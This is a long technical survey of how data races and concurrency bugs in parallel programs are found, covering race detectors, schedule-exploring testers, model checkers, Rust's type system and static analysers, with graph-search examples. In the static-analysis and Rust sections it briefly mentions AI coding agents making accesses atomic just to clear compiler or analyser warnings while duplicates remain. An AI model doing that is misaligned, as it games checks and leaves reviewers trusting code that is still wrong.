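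The detector did much better in practice than this guarantee requires. In tests on 149 recorded runs, it usually detected a race even when only about one event in ten million led to a warning. It is most likely to miss a race when the two conflicting accesses are far apart, because both must fall within the same sampled stretch. On the 29 runs where fewer than 5% of the races had accesses close enough together, it still found at least one race 84% of the time on average. But nearly all of the 149 runs contained races, often a great many, and finding one of thousands is much easier than finding the only one. The method is therefore useful for quickly rejecting badly synchronised programs, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a program has no rare races.

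### Races on graphics processors

GPU kernels are harder to check because thousands of threads may run at once and share data through two kinds of memory. The hardware groups threads into blocks. Each block has its own small, fast *shared memory*, and threads in any block can access the much larger *global memory*.

NVIDIA's race detector, racecheck, checks for races in shared memory but not in global memory, where a graph program normally keeps its edges, distances and visited flags. A typical GPU translation of variant A would keep the flags in global memory, so racecheck would not report the race on them.

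Research tools do check global memory. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (Nayak, Ghosh and Basu, 2026) compares several of them on 22 GPU programs. One, iGUARD, checks a kernel as it runs, which can slow the kernel down by up to 60 times and needs at least four times as much memory. It missed 9 of the 15 real races in these programs because they did not occur during the runs it checked. The paper's own tool, which analyses the code without running it, found all 15.

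The count of 15 may favour their tool because it excludes any race that every tool missed. The comparison still shows how much a detector can miss when it depends on a few runs.

Older kernels can also develop races on newer hardware. Threads on NVIDIA processors run in groups of 32 called *warps*, and the threads in a warp used to execute each instruction together. Some programmers relied on this and left out explicit synchronisation. Since NVIDIA's Volta processors, threads in the same warp can be at different points in the code, so the program has to state where they must wait for each other. An agent that learned from older code could easily leave out the synchronisation too.

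### Do sanitisers catch every incorrect parallel program?

Some AI developers already rely on sanitisers to make generated code safe. In *Small Language Models as Compiler Experts*, Devadiga (2025) asked three small language models to parallelise programs that included matrix multiplication and breadth-first search. The paper states that sanitiser-based checks detect and reject all incorrect transformations, and that the system therefore never outputs unsafe parallel code.

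The published results don't establish this. The table shows those results for the best prompting method and for two compilers that parallelise code without a language model.

| Method | Verified | Free of races | Memory-safe | Passed sanitisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, best prompts | 88% | 91% | 94% | 85% |
| LLVM Polly | 95% | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| GCC | 92% | 94% | 96% | 90% |

Of the language model's programs, 12% failed verification and 15% failed the sanitisers. The paper does not report how many failed both, so the sanitisers may have caught all of the programs that verification showed to be wrong, or none of them.

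At least 3% of the programs must have passed verification and then failed a sanitiser. These failures could be real races that left the output correct, which would be a good argument for using sanitisers, or they could be false alarms. The paper's example of generated code uses OpenMP, but Devadiga does not name the sanitisers or say whether the checks used Archer. The 10% failure rate for GCC, a mature compiler, makes false alarms a serious possibility.

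A proper test would need programs with known faults, such as the kernels in which Sarkar planted mistakes, so that the tester could count how many the sanitisers caught. If a sanitiser's own reports are used to decide which programs are free of races, a program whose races it misses will appear safe.

Improving the sanitisers could not make the claim true in general, because some wrong programs contain none of the faults that sanitisers detect. Variant B is one such program if its reads and writes are atomic and its queue is large enough.

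## Exploring thread schedules systematically

A single badly timed pause makes variant B lose a bit, even with atomic reads and writes. Controlled concurrency testing produces such pauses deliberately. A tool takes over scheduling from the operating system and runs one thread at a time. Whenever a thread reaches a lock, an atomic operation or another *scheduling point*, the tool picks which thread runs next. It records these choices, so a programmer can replay a failing run exactly.

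The tool only makes a failure more likely, so the test still needs a way to detect one, such as a crash, a deadlock or a comparison with the right distances.

### CHESS, Fray and where to switch threads

CHESS, the Microsoft tool that found the deadlock after 6,737 interleavings, brought this method to large commercial programs in 2008. It lets each thread run uninterrupted by default and tries schedules with few preemptions first. For a program with *k* steps, the number of schedules with *c* preemptions grows roughly as *k* to the power *c*, much more slowly than the total number of schedules, which grows exponentially. Musuvathi and colleagues report 27 bugs in eight Microsoft systems. Of these, 25 were new, and 21 of those had not appeared in months of stress testing.

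Fray (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is a current tool for Java. It adds an extra lock beside each lock or atomic variable in the program, and only the thread Fray has chosen to run can take that extra lock. Fray switches threads only at synchronisation operations, which leaves far fewer schedules to try.

If a program has no data races, testing only the schedules that switch threads at synchronisation operations misses no failures. The proof considers neighbouring steps by two threads that involve no synchronisation. Without data races, these steps can't affect each other, so their order can be swapped. Repeating such swaps turns any failing schedule into one that switches threads only at synchronisation operations and still fails.

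The proof does not hold for variant A in its original form. Within a level, threads synchronise only at the `atomic_fetch_add`, which comes after a thread has read and set the flag. A tool that switches threads only there would always run the read and the write together, so it would never produce a duplicate. Fray has an option to switch at every memory access, but this is much slower, and Li and colleagues advise using a race detector first. Once the programmer has made the flag's accesses atomic, Fray can pause a thread between them.

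### Random priorities

The simplest way to pick schedules is to choose a thread at random at every step, but this can miss easy bugs. The Rust testing library Shuttle includes a test that fails only if the scheduler chooses the same thread about 20 times in a row. Choosing between two threads at random would do that about once in a million runs.

Probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT, finds the same failure half the time. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues) describes the method. The scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. At a few randomly chosen steps, it lowers the running thread's priority below all the others.

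The chance of finding a bug depends on its *depth*, the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it. Using an object before another thread has created it usually has depth 1. The lost bit in variant B has depth 2: thread 1 must read the word before thread 2 writes it, and thread 2 must write it before thread 1 writes it back. For a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps in total, one run of PCT finds a bug of depth *d* with at least this probability:

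```text
1 / (n × k^(d−1))
```

For the bit to be lost, thread 2 should start with the lowest priority, which has a 1/*n* chance. The scheduler must then lower thread 1's priority below thread 2's just after thread 1 reads the word, and it has a 1/*k* chance of picking that step. Thread 2 now runs and sets its bit, which thread 1 later overwrites. Each further constraint needs another priority drop at the right step, again with a 1/*k* chance. The scheduler makes these choices independently, so the probabilities multiply.

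| Run | Threads | Steps | Depth | Guaranteed chance per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 2 | 100 | 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Large graph | 32 | 1 billion | 2 | About 3 in 100 billion |

About 600 runs of the small test would find the bug with 95% probability. Reaching the same probability on the large graph would take about 96 billion runs, so the guarantee is useful only for small tests.

The actual chance can be much higher, because the guarantee assumes that the priority must drop at one particular step. If a priority drop at any of a million steps would cause the fault, the chance on the large graph rises to about 3 in 100,000. Burckhardt and colleagues found a bug in Microsoft's Dryad system in 16% of runs, although the guarantee was only 0.002%. Their stress tests never found it in a million runs. In a queue shared by several threads, adding threads raised the chance of finding a bug,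 even though the guarantee fell.

Their implementation also reduces *k* by counting only synchronisation steps and treating phases separately when only one thread can run between them. This would suit a breadth-first search, whose barriers separate the levels. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* improves the guarantee for bugs that involve few variables. A graph search may gain less, because its threads access a single array, `visited`, for every edge they follow.

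### What random schedulers find

Randomised search usually does better than systematic search on large programs, according to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025), and both Amazon and Microsoft have used randomised search. Fray can find bugs that ordinary test runs miss. Li and colleagues ran it for ten minutes on each of 2,664 existing tests from Kafka, Lucene and Guava, three mature Java projects that regularly ran these tests and expected them to pass. Fray found schedules that made 371 of the tests fail. The failures came from 18 bugs, 16 of which developers had confirmed.

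One of the Kafka bugs was about four years old, and the project already had tests that could trigger it. Only POS, one of Fray's four search methods, found it within ten minutes. POS gives threads new random priorities when they compete for the same lock or variable. It made 363 tests fail, but 204 of those failures depended on timers and may be very unlikely in practice.

*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) compares several schedulers on 75 programs, each with 20 planted bugs, and gives each scheduler five hours per program. The paper's own system has an AI agent read the code, guess where a bug might be, and give the scheduler a few ordering constraints to enforce.

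| Scheduler | Bugs found out of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| REINS, guided by an agent | 769 |
| SURW, which aims to sample schedules evenly | 731 |
| RFF, which uses feedback from earlier runs | 645 |
| PCT with *d* = 10 | 489 |
| Random thread at each step | 439 |
| PCT with *d* = 3 | 413 |

The best scheduler found only about half of the bugs. Some of the remaining bugs need particular input data, and all the schedulers used the same starting input for each program. Changing the schedule cannot expose a bug in code that the program never runs with that input. Time also limited the results, since the three best schedulers were still finding bugs when the five hours ended.

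The agent's lead over SURW is small, and the agent used as many as 153 million input tokens on a single program. But it found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed three of them. REINS detects only visible failures such as crashes and hangs, so it would not report a search that finishes normally with one wrong distance.

### Partial-order reduction

A stateless model checker tries to cover every schedule of a small test. It restarts the program for each schedule instead of storing all the states it has visited. *Partial-order reduction* lets it skip schedules that differ only in the order of independent steps.

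Suppose variant A uses atomic reads and writes, and thread 1 claims vertex 3 while thread 2 claims vertex 5. Each thread reads its vertex's flag and then writes it. These four steps can run in six possible orders. Because the threads use different bytes, swapping any two neighbouring steps from different threads doesn't change the result. All six orders are therefore equivalent, and the model checker has to run only one.

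If both threads check the same vertex, there are again six schedules. In the list below, `R1` is thread 1's read of the flag and `W1` is its write. A thread that reads 1 doesn't write.

```text
R1 W1 R2       only thread 1 claims the vertex
R2 W2 R1       only thread 2 claims the vertex
R1 R2 W1 W2    both claim it
R2 R1 W1 W2    equivalent to the line above
R1 R2 W2 W1    both claim it
R2 R1 W2 W1    equivalent to the line above
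```

Swapping two reads of the same flag doesn't change the result, but swapping a read and a write can, and so can swapping two writes. The model checker therefore runs four schedules, including two that put the vertex in the queue twice.

The search's shared queue counter makes the reduction much less effective. The slot each `atomic_fetch_add` returns depends on which thread goes first, so swapping two calls from different threads changes their results. If two threads each claim ten vertices, they can take their 20 slots in 184,756 different orders. The model checker has to treat all of these orders as different, even though they lead to the same distances. If each thread had its own queue and the threads had no vertices in common, all the orders would be equivalent.

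CHESS gets a similar reduction by recording the happens-before order of the runs it has tried. If two runs of a program without data races have the same happens-before order, they reach the same state, and CHESS doesn't explore that state again.

### Model checkers and their memory models

GenMC, a stateless model checker for C, covers all executions of a program without loops, according to *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025). For a program with loops, it needs a limit on how often they repeat. Besides the results that are possible when threads simply take turns, GenMC can explore the extra results that weaker memory models allow, including RC11, a corrected version of the C and C++ memory model.

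Java PathFinder, which checked the *CONCUR* programs, interprets Java code and records the states it has visited. Interpretation makes it slow and limits which libraries a program can use. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Java PathFinder found 27 of 53 known bugs, while Fray found 46. Java PathFinder also could not run any of the 2,664 tests from the three Java projects.

The Rust tool Loom covers the possible executions of a small test, using partial-order reduction. It models many, but not all, effects of weak memory. According to its documentation, Loom treats reads and writes that use the strictest ordering as if they used a weaker one, which can cause false alarms. It also leaves out some executions that the C and C++ rules allow, so it can miss bugs.

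Shuttle instead runs random schedules, including those chosen by PCT, and can handle much larger tests. But it treats every atomic operation as if it used the strictest ordering. If `x` and `done` in the earlier example were atomic variables with the weakest ordering, another thread could still see `done` change before `x` on some processors, but Shuttle couldn't find this bug no matter how many schedules it tried.

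| Tool | Schedules it tries | Memory model |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | Those with few preemptions | Threads take turns |
| Fray | Random | Threads take turns; assumes no data races |
| Shuttle | Random | Threads take turns |
| Java PathFinder | All within its limits | Threads take turns |
| Loom | All of a small test, with gaps | Part of the C and C++ model |
| GenMC | All, once loops have a limit | RC11 and several others |

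Amazon uses both Rust tools on ShardStore, a storage system written in Rust for its S3 service. Bornholt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* that even relatively small tests of the whole system have tens of thousands of steps, and the largest have more than a million. They use Loom for small, critical pieces of code and Shuttle for the larger tests.

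Before code review, a Loom test with three background threads found a bug that could have lost recent data. One thread had written new data to disk but had not yet recorded its location. Another thread found nothing pointing to the data and cleared that part of the disk.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker analyses a program without running it. It turns the program into a logical formula that is true only if some execution breaks a rule, then gives the formula to an automatic solver. CBMC does this for C programs. Dartagnan specialises in concurrent code and takes the memory model as an input, so a programmer can check the same code under the rules for x86, Arm or C.

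For two threads that check one flag in variant A, with atomic accesses, the formula could look like this. `R1` and `W1` are now the times of thread 1's read and write, and `r1` is the value it reads.

```text
Order within threads:  R1 < W1  and  R2 < W2
Values read:           r1 = 0 if R1 < W2, otherwise 1
                       r2 = 0 if R2 < W1, otherwise 1
Fault:                 r1 = 0  and  r2 = 0
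```

The solver can satisfy every line with `R1 = 1`, `R2 = 2`, `W1 = 3` and `W2 = 4`, a schedule that puts the vertex in the queue twice. In variant C, the compare-and-swap reads and writes in one step, so `R1 = W1` and `R2 = W2`. The fault would then require each thread to go before the other, so the formula has no solution. This proves that no schedule of these two threads claims the vertex twice.

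The solver can also treat the input as unknown. For example, five vertices have ten possible undirected edges, so there are 1,024 possible graphs, and one formula can cover all of them. GenMC and Loom would normally need a test that enumerates the graphs.

A formula has a fixed length, so the tool copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times. If it copies the neighbour loop four times, the result covers only vertices with at most four neighbours. CBMC can check whether a loop could have continued past the limit. Without that check, a clean result may leave out longer executions without warning. The number of threads also has a limit, and raising any of these limits makes the formula harder to solve.

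Amazon's engineers used a similar tool on the code that reads ShardStore's data from disk. They proved that no sequence of bytes up to a certain length could crash the code, then tested it on longer random sequences.

### Verified up to 3 threads and 5 vertices

If a tool has verified a graph search "up to 3 threads and 5 vertices", it has found no violation of the stated properties in any schedule of up to three threads on any graph of up to five vertices. This holds under the tool's memory model. If the tool also limited preemptions, it covered only schedules within that limit. The result does not extend to a fourth thread or a sixth vertex unless a separate argument shows that larger cases behave like smaller ones.

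Such a check is enough to find the lost bit in variant B. On a ring of five vertices, two are next to the source and the other two are at distance 2. If two threads claim the far pair at the same time, one of those vertices can lose its bit. At the next level, the search crosses the edge between them and changes that vertex's distance from 2 to 3. The error takes two threads and a single preemption, and a specification that requires correct distances will expose it.

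But variant A with atomic accesses would pass the same check and still have a memory error. On a graph of five vertices, its queue has five slots, so one level would have to add six entries to overflow it. Each thread can add a given vertex only once per level, and no graph of that size allows more than four entries. The smallest graph that can overflow the queue with up to three threads has seven vertices: the source, two vertices next to it, and four more each joined to both. Two threads can then add eight entries to a queue with seven slots.

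The overflow also needs at least four duplicates, and each one requires a thread to pause between reading a flag and writing it. A search limited to two preemptions would therefore miss it on a graph of any size. PCT would need *d* = 5, and its guaranteed minimum chance of finding the overflow with two threads and 100 steps would fall to 1 in 200 million. A scheduler that picks a random thread at every step could do better because it switches threads much more often.

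### Do small cases expose most bugs?

Musuvathi and colleagues argue that errors in complex systems come from complicated interleavings of simple scenarios. CHESS reproduced every stress-test failure that testers had reported to them. For four failures whose cause nobody knew, it needed fewer than ten threads and two preemptions. Amazon's lost-data bug and the earlier finding that 96% of known concurrency bugs need no more than two threads also support their argument.

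Huang and colleagues similarly justify the limits in *CONCUR* by arguing that adding threads or iterations to a program that increments a shared counter would not introduce any new kind of behaviour. This is reasonable for a counter, because two threads that each increment it once can already lose a count. Variant A shows that the argument doesn't carry over to programs whose behaviour changes with size.

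Zhang and colleagues also found planted bugs that appear only when a variable reaches a particular value, which can take many interleavings. Planted bugs don't show how common this is in real code, but a graph program has many values that build up this way, such as queue lengths and edge counts.

Many programs also have code that runs only on large inputs, and checking every schedule of a small run doesn't cover it. After the agent's changes, VieCut skips its heuristic on small graphs, so a test limited to such graphs would never run the heuristic. Other programs may switch to a different search when the frontier becomes large, or enlarge an array only when it fills up.

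Amazon's tests for ShardStore had a similar problem. They used a very large cache, so they rarely reached the code that handles cache misses. The tests missed a bug in that code, which a person found during code review. When Bornholt and colleagues made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug.

Testers can often lower such limits so that a graph of ten vertices runs the code meant for ten million. In VieCut, they could turn off the rule that skips the heuristic. They can also check for an earlier sign of a bug. If the queue in variant A relies on each vertex entering only once, the test can check for duplicates instead of waiting for an overflow. That check finds a duplicate on a graph of four vertices, with two threads and one preemption.

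## Ruling out races before the program runs: Rust's types and static analysis

Checking every schedule of a small test doesn't show what happens with another thread or a larger graph. A compiler or static analyser examines the source code instead of particular runs. If it can rule out a data race, that result holds for any number of threads, any schedule and any graph. But it also rejects some correct programs, because it can't verify every valid reason a program is safe.

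### Ownership, borrowing and threads

Rust's designers wanted to make systems programming safe and concurrency easier. Turon (2015) explains in *Fearless Concurrency with Rust* that the same tools turned out to serve both aims, because memory and concurrency errors often come from code that accesses data when it shouldn't.

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, such as a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference. The compiler checks that no reference outlives the value it points to, which rules out use after free.

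A shared reference normally allows only reading, while a mutable reference also allows writing. At any moment, a value can have several shared references or a single mutable one, but not both. Every data race involves a write to data that another thread can also reach, so code that follows this rule cannot have one.

Two markers on types extend the rule to threads. `Send` means a program may move a value to another thread, and `Sync` means several threads may hold shared references to it. The compiler usually works out both from the parts a type contains. `Rc`, a pointer that counts its users with ordinary additions, has neither marker because two threads could lose a count, just as they can with `x++`. `Arc` counts atomically, so threads can share it if they can also share its contents.

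The compiler usually can't tell whether an array index is within bounds, so Rust checks indices at run time and stops the program with an error if one is too large.

### The lines that the compiler rejects

The Rust code below implements one level of variant A of the breadth-first search, without its queue. It uses Rayon, a library that runs loop iterations in parallel.

```rust
// `visited` and `dist` are ordinary vectors.
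frontier.par_iter().for_each(|&u| {
    for &v in &neighbours[u] {
        if visited[v] == 0 {
            visited[v] = 1;         // rejected
            dist[v] = level + 1;    // rejected
        }
    }
});
```

To set a flag, each thread would need a mutable reference to the whole vector `visited`, and only one such reference can exist at a time. The compiler therefore rejects the line even if no two threads would ever reach the same vertex. It rejects the next line for the same reason, and would do so even in variant C, where the compare-and-swap ensures that only one thread writes each distance.

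Programmers usually solve this by making the flags and distances atomic, because Rust allows writes to an atomic variable through a shared reference. Both versions below compile.

```rust
// Two threads can both claim v.
if visited[v].load(Relaxed) == 0 {
    visited[v].store(1, Relaxed);
    dist[v].store(level + 1, Relaxed);
}

// Only one thread can claim v.
if visited[v].compare_exchange(0, 1, Relaxed, Relaxed).is_ok() {
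    dist[v].store(level + 1, Relaxed);
}
```

The first version has no data race but still produces duplicates, and an agent working only to clear the compiler error may stop there. If the duplicates then overflow a fixed-size queue, safe Rust stops the program instead of writing past the end. Variant B with an atomic read and a separate atomic write also compiles but can still lose a bit. Using `fetch_or` fixes this by setting the bit in one step.

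Rust's atomic types do prevent one mistake from the C++ versions, the ordinary first read that programmers often add to variant C. In safe Rust, threads that share an atomic variable can only read it atomically.

Another option is a lock. A Rust `Mutex` contains the data it protects, so a thread can't reach the data without taking the lock, and the lock is released automatically when the thread has finished with the data. But two threads that take two locks in opposite orders can still deadlock. A thread can also check a flag under the lock, release the lock, and take it again to set the flag, which allows duplicates again because another thread can check the flag in between.

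Finally, a programmer can put the code in a block marked `unsafe`, where it may follow raw pointers and skip bounds checks. The code must still avoid data races, but the compiler no longer guarantees that it does.

### What the guarantee depends on

A program written in safe Rust has no data races or other undefined behaviour, provided that the unsafe code in its libraries is correct and the compiler translates the program correctly. The first condition matters for almost every program, because Rust's own vectors, threads and locks contain unsafe code.

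RustBelt, a machine-checked proof that Ralf Jung and colleagues published in 2018, supports this guarantee for a formal model of part of the language. It shows that safe code that passes the type checks can't cause undefined behaviour. If a library with unsafe code meets a condition that RustBelt defines, every safe program can use it without causing undefined behaviour. The researchers proved that several standard types, including `Arc` and `Mutex`, meet this condition. Without such a proof, a library's safety depends on its programmers' reasoning and tests, for example under Miri.

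Rust's guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers, deadlocks or race conditions such as two threads claiming the same vertex. To rule those out, a programmer needs a specification and a tool such as Verus that can prove that Rust code meets it.

### Porting irregular programs to Rust

In *When Is Parallelism Fearless and Zero-Cost with Rust?*, Abdi, Posluns and colleagues (2024) examined how far the guarantee reaches in demanding parallel code. They translated 14 benchmarks from C++ to Rust, including breadth-first search, shortest paths, spanning forests and sorting, then classified every access to shared data in the parallel parts of the source code.

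| Where the parallel tasks write | Share of accesses | How Rust can prevent races |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, they only read | 11% | Compiler check |
| To their own element, block or half of an array | 60% | Compiler check, with Rayon |
| To ranges listed in another array | 7% | Cheap check at run time |
| To single positions listed in another array | 13% | Expensive check at run time, or atomics |
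| Anywhere, with possible overlaps | 9% | Atomics or locks |

The last three rows are irregular accesses, which make up 29% of the total. All 14 programs contain some, so the compiler's checks were not enough for any complete program. These percentages are shares of the code, so the irregular accesses may take more or less than 29% of the running time.

A typical write to a single position listed in another array is `out[offsets[i]] = input[i]`. If two entries of `offsets` are equal, two threads write to the same place. The algorithm may guarantee that all the entries differ, but the compiler cannot verify this. Atomic writes remove the data race but hide the mistake if there are duplicates. Checking every entry for duplicates makes a program that finds the longest repeated substring of a text 2.8 times slower.

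Ranges take much less work to check, because each range only has to start no earlier than the previous one ends. ParEVO's example of a list of events can use ranges, since a running total gives each row of the table its own range. In Rust, each task can receive only its own range. If the second pass tries to write more events than the first pass counted, the program stops instead of overwriting the next row's events.

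In their main speed comparison, Abdi and colleagues kept unsafe code for the single positions and most of the overlapping accesses. The Rust programs were on average 1.09 times as fast as the C++ ones on one thread, but 1.44 times slower on 24 threads. Since these versions avoided the slow checks, the slowdown doesn't measure how much safety slows a program down. The researchers suspect that Rayon distributes work less efficiently than the C++ system, although the two programs that don't use Rayon also gained less from extra threads.

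Replacing the unsafe code with checks or synchronisation made programs take, on average, 1.3 times as long on one thread and 2.1 times as long on 24. The slowdown varied widely. Atomic reads and writes with the weakest ordering added almost no time, but a histogram program took four times as long because its records were too large for atomic operations and needed locks. The flags and distances of a breadth-first search are small enough for atomics, so the search should avoid the slowdown from locks, although variant C's compare-and-swaps still take extra time.

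Atomic reads may add more overhead on graphics processors. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) compares one irregular kernel in three languages and finds that Rust performs close to hand-written CUDA C++. It attributes Rust's remaining overhead to atomic reads that must bypass the processor's fastest cache. Instruction counts did not reveal this overhead.

The port also uncovered a data race in the original C++ suite. Several threads could write the same value, 1, into a table that records which characters a text contains. Programmers call this kind of race benign, but the Rust compiler rejected it. Atomic writes with the weakest memory ordering fixed the race.

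### The race in Linux's Rust Binder

Abdi and colleagues cite a survey of more than 34,000 Rust projects in which unsafe concurrent code was rare. Such code can still do serious damage, as it did in the Rust rewrite of Binder, the part of Android's Linux kernel that passes messages between programs. Red Hot Cyber's *Linux Kernel CVE-2025-68260 Vulnerability Fixed* (2025) describes the fault as the first officially numbered vulnerability in Rust code in the main Linux kernel.

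According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68260 Detail*, the driver used an unsafe operation to remove an item from a linked list. Each item holds pointers to the previous and next items, and removal changes those pointers. The operation was supposed to be safe, according to a comment above it, because the item was always either in its owner's list or in no list.

Another function broke that assumption. It took the lock, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock, and worked through the temporary list. While it did so, a second thread could remove an item from the temporary list. The original list's lock no longer protected that item, so both threads could change its pointers at once. This corrupted memory and could crash the kernel. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates the fault's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

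Moving items out to release a lock sooner is a common optimisation that an AI agent could easily propose. A reviewer who looked only at the unsafe line would find a plausible argument and miss the function that made it false. `unsafe` marks where the compiler's checks stop, but the reviewer also has to read all the code that the argument relies on. The developers fixed Binder by taking items directly off the original list, one at a time.

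### How a static race analyser works

C and C++ have no ownership rules, so a static analyser must infer from ordinary code which accesses could race. For each pair of accesses that includes a write, it checks whether it can prove that the two use different memory or can't happen at the same time.

The example below follows one in Schwarz and Erhard (2025), *Data Race Detection by Digest-Driven Abstract Interpretation*.

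```text
Main thread                      Second thread
g = 0
start the second thread
lock a;  g = 5;  unlock a        lock a;  g = 12;  unlock a
```

The first write can't race because the second thread doesn't exist yet. The other two can't race because each thread holds lock `a` while writing. An analyser that tracks only locks would report the first write as a race, and one that tracks only when threads start would report the other two.

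Goblint, the analyser that Schwarz and Erhard work on, combines such reasons. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with descriptions that cover every possible run. It analyses each thread separately, so it doesn't need to check every interleaving. For each access, it keeps a *digest*, a summary of what must have happened beforehand. It then compares the digests in pairs, roughly as follows.

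```text
For two accesses that may use the same memory, at least one a write:
    no race if both threads hold the same lock
    no race if one access comes before any other thread starts
    no race if the same single thread makes both accesses
    no race if one thread has finished before the other access
    otherwise, report a possible race
```

Each rule is safe by itself, so one successful rule is enough to dismiss a pair. Schwarz and Erhard tested combinations of rules on 794 small programs without races.

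| What Goblint uses to exclude races | Programs proved free of races |
|---|---|
| Locks, and whether other threads have started | 492 |
| Locks, and which thread makes each access | 535 |
| The same, and which threads have finished | 681 |
| All its methods | 712 |

Locks alone were enough for fewer than a fifth of the 681 programs. In 15 of the programs, all shared accesses were atomic, so Goblint needed none of these rules. None of the combinations accepted any of the 235 programs in the collection that had a race. When the analysis finished, it took at most 20 seconds.

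### Sound analysers and bug finders in competition

Those programs come from the Competition on Software Verification, an annual contest in which tools must decide whether each program has a given fault. Schwarz and Erhard report the 2025 data-race results for the five tools that proved the most programs race-free.

| Tool | Correct "no race" | Correct "race" | Wrong "no race" | Wrong "race" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
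| CoOpeRace | 754 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Infer | 747 | 0 | 213 | 0 |
| Goblint | 712 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deagle | 685 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RacerF | 674 | 68 | 0 | 4 |

Infer reported "no race" for about 94% of the programs without races and about 91% of those with one, so its verdict provided almost no information. Its race detector for Java, RacerD, is designed to report likely bugs quickly. To scale to large programs, RacerD analyses each function only once and assumes that code takes and releases locks in matching pairs. When such a tool reports nothing, the program may still have a race, and a contest that accepts only a proof or a fault is a poor test of the tool's usefulness.

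Goblint has the opposite limitation. It confirmed no races, because its warnings only mean that it couldn't exclude a race. A programmer still has to work out whether each warning is real. CoOpeRace, which includes Goblint, also confirmed a few races.

In the data-race category of SV-COMP (2026), tools earn two points for proving a program free of races and one for finding a race. They lose 32 points for missing a race and 16 for reporting a false one. The category had 773 programs without races and 213 with one, so the highest possible score was 1,759. CoOpeRace led with 1,439 points, followed by Goblint with 1,426, the heuristic analyser RacerF with 1,398 and the bounded model checker Deagle with 1,352.

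### What happens with real programs

The competition's programs are small, so these scores make race analysis look closer to solved than it is. *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C* (Holter, Saan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of Goblint's own developers, is much less optimistic. It tests seven verifiers from the 2023 competition on 18 real C programs with an average of 6,664 lines, compared with 180 in the competition. Each run had two hours of processor time and 24 GB of memory.

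Goblint verified only two of the 18 programs, and an older analyser called Locksmith verified one of those two. The other five tools failed on all 18, often because they didn't support a library function or couldn't read the code. ThreadSanitizer found data races in at least seven programs, so those could never have passed. Up to nine others may be free of races, but no tool could verify them.

Holter and colleagues then extracted 20 common patterns from the real programs and tested each one separately. At least one tool handled 8 of them correctly. None could handle any of the patterns in which threads share an array but each uses only its own part, such as this one:

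```c
int *results = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    start_thread(work, i);    // thread i uses only results[i]
```

The tests also exposed mistakes in the verifiers. To check each pattern, the researchers usually made a second version that did contain a race. Goblint wrongly accepted the racy versions of two patterns, and Deagle those of six. Soundness is a property of an analyser's method, and the implementation can still have bugs. Goblint had made no such mistake in the 2023 competition, so its perfect score there did not rule out bugs.

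### Array indices that come from a graph

In the pattern above, an analyser could in principle prove that thread numbers never repeat. A graph search is harder to analyse because its indices come from the input. Two threads writing to `visited[edges[j]]` and `visited[edges[k]]` use the same location if `edges[j]` equals `edges[k]`. Whether this happens depends on the graph file, which the analyser doesn't have.

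Analysers usually simplify memory before addressing this question. According to Goblint's documentation, its race analysis describes a location as a known variable or allocated block plus an offset, or only by the data's type when it can't determine where a pointer leads. An index that could be any vertex therefore stands for every position in the array, and two threads that write to the array appear to collide.

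The warning for variant A is correct, because two threads can reach the same vertex. But variant C would probably produce a warning too. Its ordinary write to `dist[v]` is safe only because the compare-and-swap succeeds once per vertex, and none of the rules about locks and threads can express this. The analyser would also have to recognise that the barriers separate one level from the next. Early results from Schwarz and Erhard suggest that digests can represent barriers.

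VieCut's improved contraction step presents a similar difficulty because the program divides the merged vertices among the threads while it runs. A proof has to show that the code computing this division never assigns a vertex twice. This requires reasoning about array contents, which is much harder than tracking locks.

Checkers for parallel loops can analyse some array positions exactly. *LLOV* (Bora, Das and colleagues, 2019) checks OpenMP loops whose array indices are *affine*, meaning that each index is a sum of loop counters and fixed values, each multiplied by a constant. The loop below is based on one of the paper's examples.

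```c
for (int row = 0; row < height; row++) {
    #pragma omp parallel for
    for (int col = 1; col < width; col++)
        table[row][col] = table[row][col - 1];
}
```

Each step of the inner loop writes to one column, and the next step reads from it. Different threads may run these two steps, so the loop has a data race. The outer loop could safely run in parallel instead, because each of its steps uses a different row. LLOV reaches these conclusions by solving equations between array indices, so they hold for every array size and schedule. It can also find races between array elements that one thread processes simultaneously with vector instructions. Detectors that compare different threads miss these races.

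Some graph algorithms fit this form. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes shortest paths on a full table of distances, which it indexes with loop counters. But `visited[edges[j]]` is not affine, and LLOV has only limited support for such code. LLOV also doesn't handle OpenMP's atomic operations or critical sections, so it couldn't confirm that variant C is free of races.

An agent can also remove an analyser's warnings by making all the shared accesses atomic, but this doesn't remove variant A's duplicates. A reviewer should therefore ask why an agent made an access atomic before counting the missing warning as an improvement.

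### Language models as race detectors

A language model can read code that an analyser can't parse, and it may recognise an unusual way of synchronising threads. Early results were mixed. *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs* (Jain and Purandare, 2025) tested models including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The stronger models were good at identifying races and deadlocks when the threads' operations were simply interleaved, but all of the models had trouble with even small programs when processors could make writes visible out of program order.

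*DRPBench*, a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, requires more precise answers. A model has to name the variable and the lines involved in each race. The benchmark contains 1,003 programs from the software verification competition, in which people marked 549 data races by hand. The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of reported races that are real, with recall, the share of real races that the model finds:

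```text
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

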